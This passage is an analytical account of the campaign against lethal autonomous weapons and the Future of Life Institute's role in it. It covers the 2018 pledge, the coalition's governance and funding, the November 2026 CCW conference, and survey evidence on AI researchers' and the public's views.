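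On the day of the launch, Common Dreams (2018) reported support from more than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals. The campaign later reported over 200 organisations and 2,600 individuals, and by the time UNA-UK announced that it had signed, the totals were over 230 organisations and 3,000 people. The organisations ranged from Google DeepMind and University College London to a solar power company and the California Transhumanist Party.

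At least nine of them also belong to the campaign. They include Article 36, UNA-UK, the campaign's New Zealand branch and the Colombian campaign against landmines. The others are Canadian Unitarians for Social Justice, an Australian doctors' group opposed to war, Scientists for Global Responsibility, the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization in Pakistan and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. Article 36 is the only organisation then running the campaign that appears on the list, which does not include HRW, Amnesty International or PAX.

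A promise not to build killer robots means something from DeepMind, which could help to build them, but very little from a human rights organisation. The humanitarian groups that signed were mostly lending political support. UNA-UK hoped that combined pressure from civil society, universities and business would stigmatise the weapons and push governments to act. In April 2018 it had already joined technology companies and academics in a letter asking the British government to prohibit the weapons.

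Nobody checks whether the signatories keep the pledge, and a company could honour it while selling software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Google's later change of policy shows how easily a company can withdraw such a promise. A treaty would be harder to leave and would cover firms that never signed the pledge. The pledge was at best a stopgap, and its wording presented it as one, saying that the signatories were holding themselves to a high standard because international rules were "currently" absent.

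In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument, but Russia, the United States and a few others refused. Wareham complained that consensus had again produced a "lowest-common denominator" decision. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) went further, saying the CCW effort had "collapsed", although the expert group in fact went on meeting for years. Both the Campaign and the Institute already doubted that the CCW would ever produce a treaty.

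### Membership, governance and money

FLI seems never to have sat on the campaign's steering committee. The campaign's *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists eleven members in October 2018, with HRW as coordinator. The Nobel Women's Initiative left at the end of 2020. In March 2021 Wareham stepped down after eight years, and HRW handed coordination to Article 36, whose Richard Moyes replaced her.

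By 2025 nine organisations ran the campaign, as Stop Killer Robots lists them:

- Amnesty International
- Article 36
- Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation
- HRW
- ICRAC
- Mines Action Canada
- PAX
- Protection
- SEHLAC, a Latin American network for human security

Five of these nine had been at the founding meeting in New York in October 2012, counting PAX as the successor to IKV Pax Christi. AI companies and researchers brought attention to the cause, but humanitarian, peace and human rights groups kept control of the campaign, with ICRAC as the main group speaking for scholars.

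It is less clear whether FLI ever joined as an ordinary member. The campaign had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025, and its annual reports do not name them all. No record of FLI joining has come to light. The 2020 and 2025 reports do not mention FLI, even as a partner, although the 2025 report credits an Italian investment firm, Etica Funds, with helping on a statement for investors. This makes a close institutional tie unlikely but does not rule out membership.

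The personal ties are easier to document, and many of them involve ICRAC. Peter Asaro, who had tried to combine the two groups' arguments in 2015, now chairs ICRAC and is vice-chair of the campaign. Lucy Suchman, a vice-chair of ICRAC, signed its 2013 statement, the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge.

The only documented payment is FLI's 2015 grant to Heather Roff for her project with Article 36. There is no known record of FLI giving money to the campaign itself. In the year to March 2021, the campaign had an income of about $1.16 million, nearly all of it from foundations. Most of the income came from what the campaign described as an anonymous group of private donors based in Geneva. They gave to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which passed the money to Mines Action Canada because the campaign was not yet a legal entity and could not hold funds itself. The campaign registered as a Swiss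 association in 2023 and began to operate as one in August 2025, but it still received most of its money through the same foundation.

The campaign's anonymous donors make it impossible to rule out every financial link, but nothing points to one with FLI. According to the available accounts, the campaign did not depend on the money that funded AI safety research. The secrecy is a little awkward for a coalition so concerned with accountability, and an unfriendly government could raise questions about it.

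Staying separate had advantages for both groups. The campaign required its members to support a ban, while FLI was willing by 2020 to work on lesser measures in the meantime. FLI's *All Open Letters* also includes a September 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a subject on which the campaign takes no position. Because the groups were separate, a diplomat could support the campaign's treaty without considering superintelligence, and FLI could pursue that prohibition without consulting 300 other organisations.

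### FLI becomes a diplomatic actor

FLI's 2015 letter did not mention the UN. By 2026, FLI had more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe, including a head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir, and was organising meetings for foreign ministers.

The most prominent forum took place at Nigeria House in New York on 23 September 2026, while world leaders were in the city for the UN General Assembly. It was meant to get states to begin treaty negotiations at the CCW's review conference that November. FLI sponsored it together with six governments (Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines), the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. FLI and The Elders had already written an open letter together on threats to humanity's existence.

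Speakers used arguments from both traditions, as the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) shows. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, said that the technology was becoming more accessible and would affect far more than a few advanced states. He added that states needed assurance that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests. Russell had been making much the same case to diplomats since 2015. Eduardo Sanchez of Mexico's foreign ministry came closer to the campaign's argument from dignity when he said that people must not delegate matters of life and death to an algorithm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the campaign's own term when she said that "killer robots" must have no place in the future.

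It is uncertain whether the campaign took part, though campaigners may well have attended. FLI reported that civil society was present, but it did not name the campaign as a sponsor or quote anyone from it. The campaign had already worked with Austria, one of the sponsoring governments, on a joint event at the UN in New York the previous October.

At the forum, FLI also did work that the campaign had once mainly done. In the early years the campaign had introduced AI researchers to diplomats, such as by bringing Walsh to the UN in October 2015. By 2026 FLI could bring ministers together under its own name. Treaty supporters gained a second organiser with its own contacts, but governments had to consult two organisations with slightly different aims.

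They agreed on the immediate demand that autumn. Earlier in September the CCW's expert group had adopted its final report, and more than 70 states had joined statements saying they were willing to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Hehir told the forum that states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text". That was true but rosy. Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down by Russia and the United States. Nakamitsu called it a floor for negotiators to build on.

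### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the CCW launch negotiations. Four of them had sponsored the New York forum. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

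The United States had instead proposed, in a paper of 4 November, that the expert group spend five more years on a non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). It argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed, and that such rules would avoid creating one set of laws for states that had ratified a treaty and another for everyone else. The first point has some merit, since treaties are slow to amend, but a rule that a government can drop at any time gives its rivals little reason to limit their own weapons.

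Stop Killer Robots came to the conference counting 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that only about a dozen opposed one. By the middle of the week the campaign counted 98 supporters at the conference itself, but a single opponent was enough to stop them.

By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the plan in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Some wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and others preferred "instrument" to "protocol". Delegates also disagreed about content, and one draft suggested that the new text would mainly clarify existing law and add rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which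 states attach protocols.

The majority gave way in stages overnight. It moved from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to that instrument without the presumption. After Russia also rejected the word "negotiate", states agreed early on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They left open whether it would be binding, and any state can still block it.

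Treaty supporters got a deadline and the word "instrument", and the United States got a shorter version of the process it had asked for. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, presented the result as an agreement to start drafting, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. The conference did not meet that goal, because states had avoided any mention of treaty negotiations.

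### Geneva or somewhere else

Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, and van Rooijen condemned the outcome within hours. Tegmark called it an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussion for years, and complained that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year while the weapons enabled atrocities. Van Rooijen said delay put civilians and humanity at risk, and her organisation lamented a "watered-down mandate". HRW called the result disappointing. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London and one of ICRAC's liaisons to the campaign, thought it raised doubts about whether the CCW was still a viable place to negotiate.

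Tegmark and Van Rooijen described the danger slightly differently. Tegmark spoke of "Slaughterbots", the name of FLI's film, and said the risks were already reality. Van Rooijen referred to autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", which also covers systems that only recommend targets. The campaign had added these to its mandate in 2025. Her wording fits the evidence from current wars better, since activists themselves told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used only in select instances. But it also covers more than the weapons the CCW was discussing.

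Tegmark argued that countries had agreed on disarmament in tense times before, and urged frustrated states to take the issue "elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He presumably meant the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. This was a change of emphasis for FLI, which had spent September asking ministers to start negotiations in the CCW. However, Hehir had told Newsweek on the first day of the conference that states should use every mechanism "both within and beyond" the CCW.

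Van Rooijen has been less explicit. Before the conference she asked for negotiations with a time limit, but she is not known to have named a preferred forum since. The campaign has long had doubts about the CCW. Wareham wrote in her last report as coordinator that it looked "unlikely to deliver a credible outcome". In May 2025 the campaign sent 19 people to the General Assembly's first consultations on the weapons, which 96 states attended. Yet it kept asking the CCW for a mandate until the end. The campaign has more to lose than FLI by giving up on the CCW and may now be reluctant to do so, since its secretariat is in Geneva and its members will probably have to follow the next two years of talks whatever happens in New York.

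Løvold also concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder, Beatrice Fihn, previously led the campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty is an obvious model for Tegmark's proposal. The General Assembly voted to open negotiations on it, and governments adopted it in 2017 over the objections of the nuclear powers, none of which has joined.

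A majority in the Assembly might not be willing to do the same for autonomous weapons. In December 2025, 164 countries voted there for a resolution, but it asked the CCW's members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". Some of those countries may have voted for it because it kept the matter in a forum where Russia and the United States have a veto. Austria and its allies would need them to go much further and support a negotiation that the major military powers could not block and probably would not join.

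## What the researchers' support added to the campaign

By November 2026, the campaign had been asking for a treaty for thirteen years, eleven of them with the researchers' public support, but states had still not agreed to negotiate one. The campaign might have done worse without the researchers, but no study has compared it with a similar campaign that lacked their support, because there has not been one. Claims about their effect therefore rest on the order of events, statements by the people involved, and surveys that were mostly about other topics.

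### Before and after the letter

The press reacted quickly to the letter. Frank Sauer wrote for the Arms Control Association in October 2016 that autonomous weapons had drawn widespread media attention, particularly since the letter came out.

Governments moved more slowly. In October 2015 the campaign counted eight that supported a ban. The number rose steadily to 19 by the autumn of 2017 and 30 by the spring of 2020, with no obvious jump after the letter. By November 2026 the campaign counted 130 that wanted a binding instrument, which is easier to support than a complete ban. By then the Red Cross had also recommended a treaty. It is unclear whether the letter helped to win over many of these governments or hardly any.

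There is better testimony about the campaign itself. Rosert and Sauer (2020) report in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that governments agree almost unanimously that the campaign got the weapons onto the UN's arms control agenda. States from the Global South also regularly credit it in official statements with influencing the talks. Diplomats have reasons to be polite about campaigners they meet every year, so their testimony is weaker evidence than a measurement of influence. There seems to be no similar testimony about the researchers who signed the letter.

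### Scarce experts

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) makes the fullest case that the researchers mattered. Belfield was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, so Belfield was writing about people close to his own institution. The paper offers two explanations of how AI researchers get their way.

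First, AI researchers form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want the same policy. The nuclear strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 are a standard example. Such a group is more persuasive when the issue is new and uncertain, and when the group can reach decision-makers, gets involved early and is more united than its opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers met these conditions fairly well. The one weakness he saw was that nobody would have figures on the harm autonomous weapons do until armies had used them.

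His second explanation concerns the labour market. Employers found AI specialists very hard to replace, and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. A company whose specialists refuse a project cannot easily find others to do it, and one that sells to the public, as Google does, also has to worry about bad publicity. But few of these workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements not to talk about their work.

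Belfield counts three main successes on weapons: the subject's place on the international agenda, the promise by the South Korean university KAIST, and Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's Project Maven. He concedes that the researchers had not won a ban or stopped military research. He compares the campaign's prospects to those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns at a similar stage. That comparison is generous, because the landmine campaign began in 1992 and had its treaty by the end of 1997, while the campaign against killer robots was nearly seven years old when he wrote.

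The claim about the agenda is plausible if the "AI community" is defined as broadly as Belfield defines it. That definition includes campaigners and employees of non-governmental organisations, so it covers the academics who founded ICRAC in 2009. But we can learn little about the letter from the claim, because states had agreed to discuss the weapons 20 months before the letter appeared.

The KAIST and Google cases are stronger evidence. In both, people with scarce skills made a specific demand, and the institution gave way within days or a few months. It is reasonable to infer that the pressure caused the change, although KAIST denied ever planning such weapons. But Google has since dropped its promise not to work on AI for weapons, and Belfield had warned that the researchers' power could fade if the supply of specialists grew or their agreement weakened.

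He also describes American military AI as a game with three players (employees, managers and the government), any of whom can block a change by refusing. This exaggerates the power of a refusal, because the government does not need every company. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by barring the model (ARI, *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons*, 2026). A refusal by managers, as in this case, should be a stronger veto than a petition from staff, but it can keep AI out of such weapons only if every other capable supplier refuses too.

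### What researchers told surveys

Belfield's argument requires researchers to agree with one another. The thousands of signatures on the letter cannot establish that, because people who disagreed did not sign, so a survey is a better test.

A survey published in 2021 went to people who had presented work at leading machine learning conferences. About one in six of those invited responded, 524 in all, and 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected much less to other military work, such as logistics software. People who care about ethics may have been more likely to reply, so the true figure could be lower, but the survey suggests that the letter's signatories were not a fringe group.

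It is harder to know how many would act on that opinion, because people can say in a questionnaire that they would resign or speak out without having to do it. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The survey covered harmful products in general, not just weapons.

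CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, seemed to find the opposite when it asked 160 AI professionals about working on US Department of Defense projects. Nearly 40% were neutral and 38% positive. But its battlefield example was an augmented reality headset for soldiers, and it did not ask directly about autonomous weapons. Respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones, and around 40% said a defensive purpose would make them more willing to take part. This fits the 2015 letter quite well, since its signatories opposed offensive autonomous weapons but accepted other military uses of AI.

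Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the field's enormous growth. Larger surveys of AI researchers have followed, but they dealt mainly with the technology's future and risks, and none seems to have repeated the question about weapons, so nobody knows whether 58% would still strongly object. Belfield expected that a larger community, whose members had not all attended the same few conferences, might be less united.

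### What did not carry over from landmines and lasers

Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so the criticism he published with Elvira Rosert, a political scientist at Hamburg, came partly from inside the campaign. They divided a campaign's strategy into three parts: how it presents the issue, how it wins allies and pressures governments, and which forum it chooses. They compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons on each part, with the cluster munitions ban as a further reference point. They do not claim to show which part matters most, and two successes and one unfinished case would be too few to do so.

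They thought the second part had transferred well. The campaign had built a wide coalition, educated diplomats and reached the public. The researchers' letters and the film "Slaughterbots" belong to this part, so the researchers added most where the campaign was already strong.

The campaign faced difficulties with both the weapon and the forum. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs and figures from field hospitals, and anyone can imagine going blind. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic injury. They are also hard to define as a category, because engineers can add autonomy to almost anything and an operator may use it for some tasks but not others. This makes the weapons hard to stigmatize, and stigma had been central to the landmine campaign.

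The argument about telling civilians from soldiers also transferred poorly from landmines to autonomous weapons, because a mine will never be able to make that distinction, while a targeting system may improve. Rosert and Sauer had already warned in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the argument makes the weapons acceptable once people believe the weapons can distinguish. The name "killer robots" caused another problem by making the subject seem futuristic. The same problem had affected lasers in the 1970s, when governments classed them as future weapons and considered napalm more urgent.

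The researchers could have helped with some of this, since more accurate weapons would not refute their warning about an arms race. "Slaughterbots" also showed victims of a weapon that had hardly any yet, though opponents could dismiss them as fictional. Rosert and Sauer nevertheless recommended human dignity as the main argument because, unlike the arms race warning, it did not depend on predicting the weapons' consequences. They also advised the campaign to ask for a duty of human control instead of a ban. The campaign had begun to do this in its 2019 treaty plan, and it has since given dignity more prominence. Both changes moved it towards the critics' position rather than the letter's.

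Third, they thought in 2020 that it was too early to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Only 30 states backed a ban, Austria was the only EU member among them, and no government was leading as Canada had on landmines. Theory suggested that a new rule would spread by itself only after about a third of all states, including influential ones, supported it. They recommended challenging the convention's practice of deciding by consensus, which they described as a tradition that its text does not strictly require.

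After the failed review conference of 2021, World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared* took a less patient view. The landmine and cluster munition campaigners had each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while this campaign had stayed for two conference cycles. The article attributes part of the delay to the pandemic. Well over a third of all states are now supporters, but the big military powers remain opposed, and computer scientists had no special ability to change that.

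### Whether the arms-race argument persuaded the powers

The signatories warned of an arms race that only major military powers could start, so those powers were their most important audience. By Stuart Russell's account, the warning did not persuade them. He had given dozens of presentations and led a delegation of scientists to the White House, but in 2022 he wrote that policy advocacy, public outreach and small-group expert consensus had "all yielded little progress so far". The United States had offered a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, and the November 2026 result also left states free to avoid binding rules.

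One reason may be that a warning about an arms race can lead a government either to seek a treaty or to try to win the race. Trying to win looks safer if the government does not trust its rivals to keep a treaty.

Some members of the public seem to reason this way. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that American defence officials describe competition with China in similar terms. The poll cannot show what influenced the officials, but it does show how an argument meant to stop the weapons could help the people who want to build them.

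Russell had doubted that moral appeals would sway governments, yet the two defence figures he names as unexpected critics of the weapons both made moral objections. Roger Carr, chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, said in a 2016 debate that delegating decisions to kill to machines was "fundamentally wrong", and pledged that his company would never allow it. In 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. Neither remark committed a government to anything, but if the examples favour either case, they favour the campaign's moral one.

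The researchers had more success with opinion outside government. Russell notes that even the Financial Times supported a ban after the letter. In 2015 he told diplomats in Geneva that the AI community was in the process of taking a position, but in 2022 he was still trying to get the profession to commit to one. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with about 400,000 members, was working on a policy position, and Russell was starting to assemble a task force at the Association for Computing Machinery.

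### What the polls can show

The campaign commissioned the three best-known international polls, which the research company Ipsos carried out online. In each poll, Ipsos described weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked people how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

| Survey | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
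| Late 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The first two rows come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), except for the number of countries in 2017, which comes from Amnesty International USA. The last row comes from Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 adults. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports 62% opposed, or 75% excluding the undecided.

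The samples are large and the answers fairly consistent, so it is safe to say that most people who saw this question opposed the weapons. In ten countries, however, including China, India and Russia, the 2020–21 samples were richer, more urban or better educated than the general population. The polls are much less informative about who persuaded the respondents. Ipsos first asked the question 18 months after the letter, so its series has no earlier figure for comparison. Opposition rose by five points between the first two surveys and then stayed level. "Slaughterbots" was released between those two surveys, but the set of countries also changed.

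Among opponents in the last survey, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42% feared technical failures and 24% thought the weapons would be illegal. The campaign was already making all of these arguments before the letter. The researchers' main argument, about an arms race, is not among the reasons Ipsos reports, so the polls cannot show whether it had reached anyone.

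Opposing a weapon's use is also different from wanting a treaty. A YouGov poll for the campaign asked people in ten European countries about a treaty. Swissinfo's *Poll* reports that 72% of the Swiss and 81% of the Irish favoured a ban, and that only 13% of people across the ten countries thought their own country should not support one.

Other studies suggest that the answers depend heavily on the wording, the country and the date. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute in which 71% preferred that their country fight with remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones. It also cites a 2024 study in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto in which respondents had no significant preference between the two.

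Two polls surveyed Americans in early 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 49% of 1,976 adults supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, while 21% favoured deployment. The campaign's demand goes much further, because it covers development as well as use. ARI (2026) found that 43% definitely and 23% probably wanted military safeguards against AI for mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these respondents may have cared only about surveillance.

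The most detailed recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), is less encouraging for the campaign. It surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

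People in every country liked the last of these least, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The middle is 4, although the paper prints it as 3.5 at one point.) Jungherr and his co-authors asked about a defensive system on a battlefield, and a question about weapons that attack would probably have produced lower ratings, so these results do not prove that opposition has fallen since the Ipsos polls.

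They also found that the best predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point on the scale of hawkish views on military force. Moral rejection of machines that make life-and-death decisions, which is close to the campaign's own argument, barely predicted overall support. It did predict lower ratings for the fully autonomous system.

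Respondents who feared AI's risks more also supported military AI slightly more, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. Some may have reasoned that their own army needs a technology this dangerous. Others may have thought AI important in both good and bad ways. The survey was taken at a single moment, so it cannot distinguish these explanations or establish what caused anyone's views, and it did not measure the effect of the campaign or the letter.

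In their results, people were more comfortable with AI that identifies targets for air strikes than with the fully autonomous system. The campaign decided in 2025 to oppose some systems that only recommend targets, and it will probably find the public harder to persuade about these than about fully autonomous weapons.
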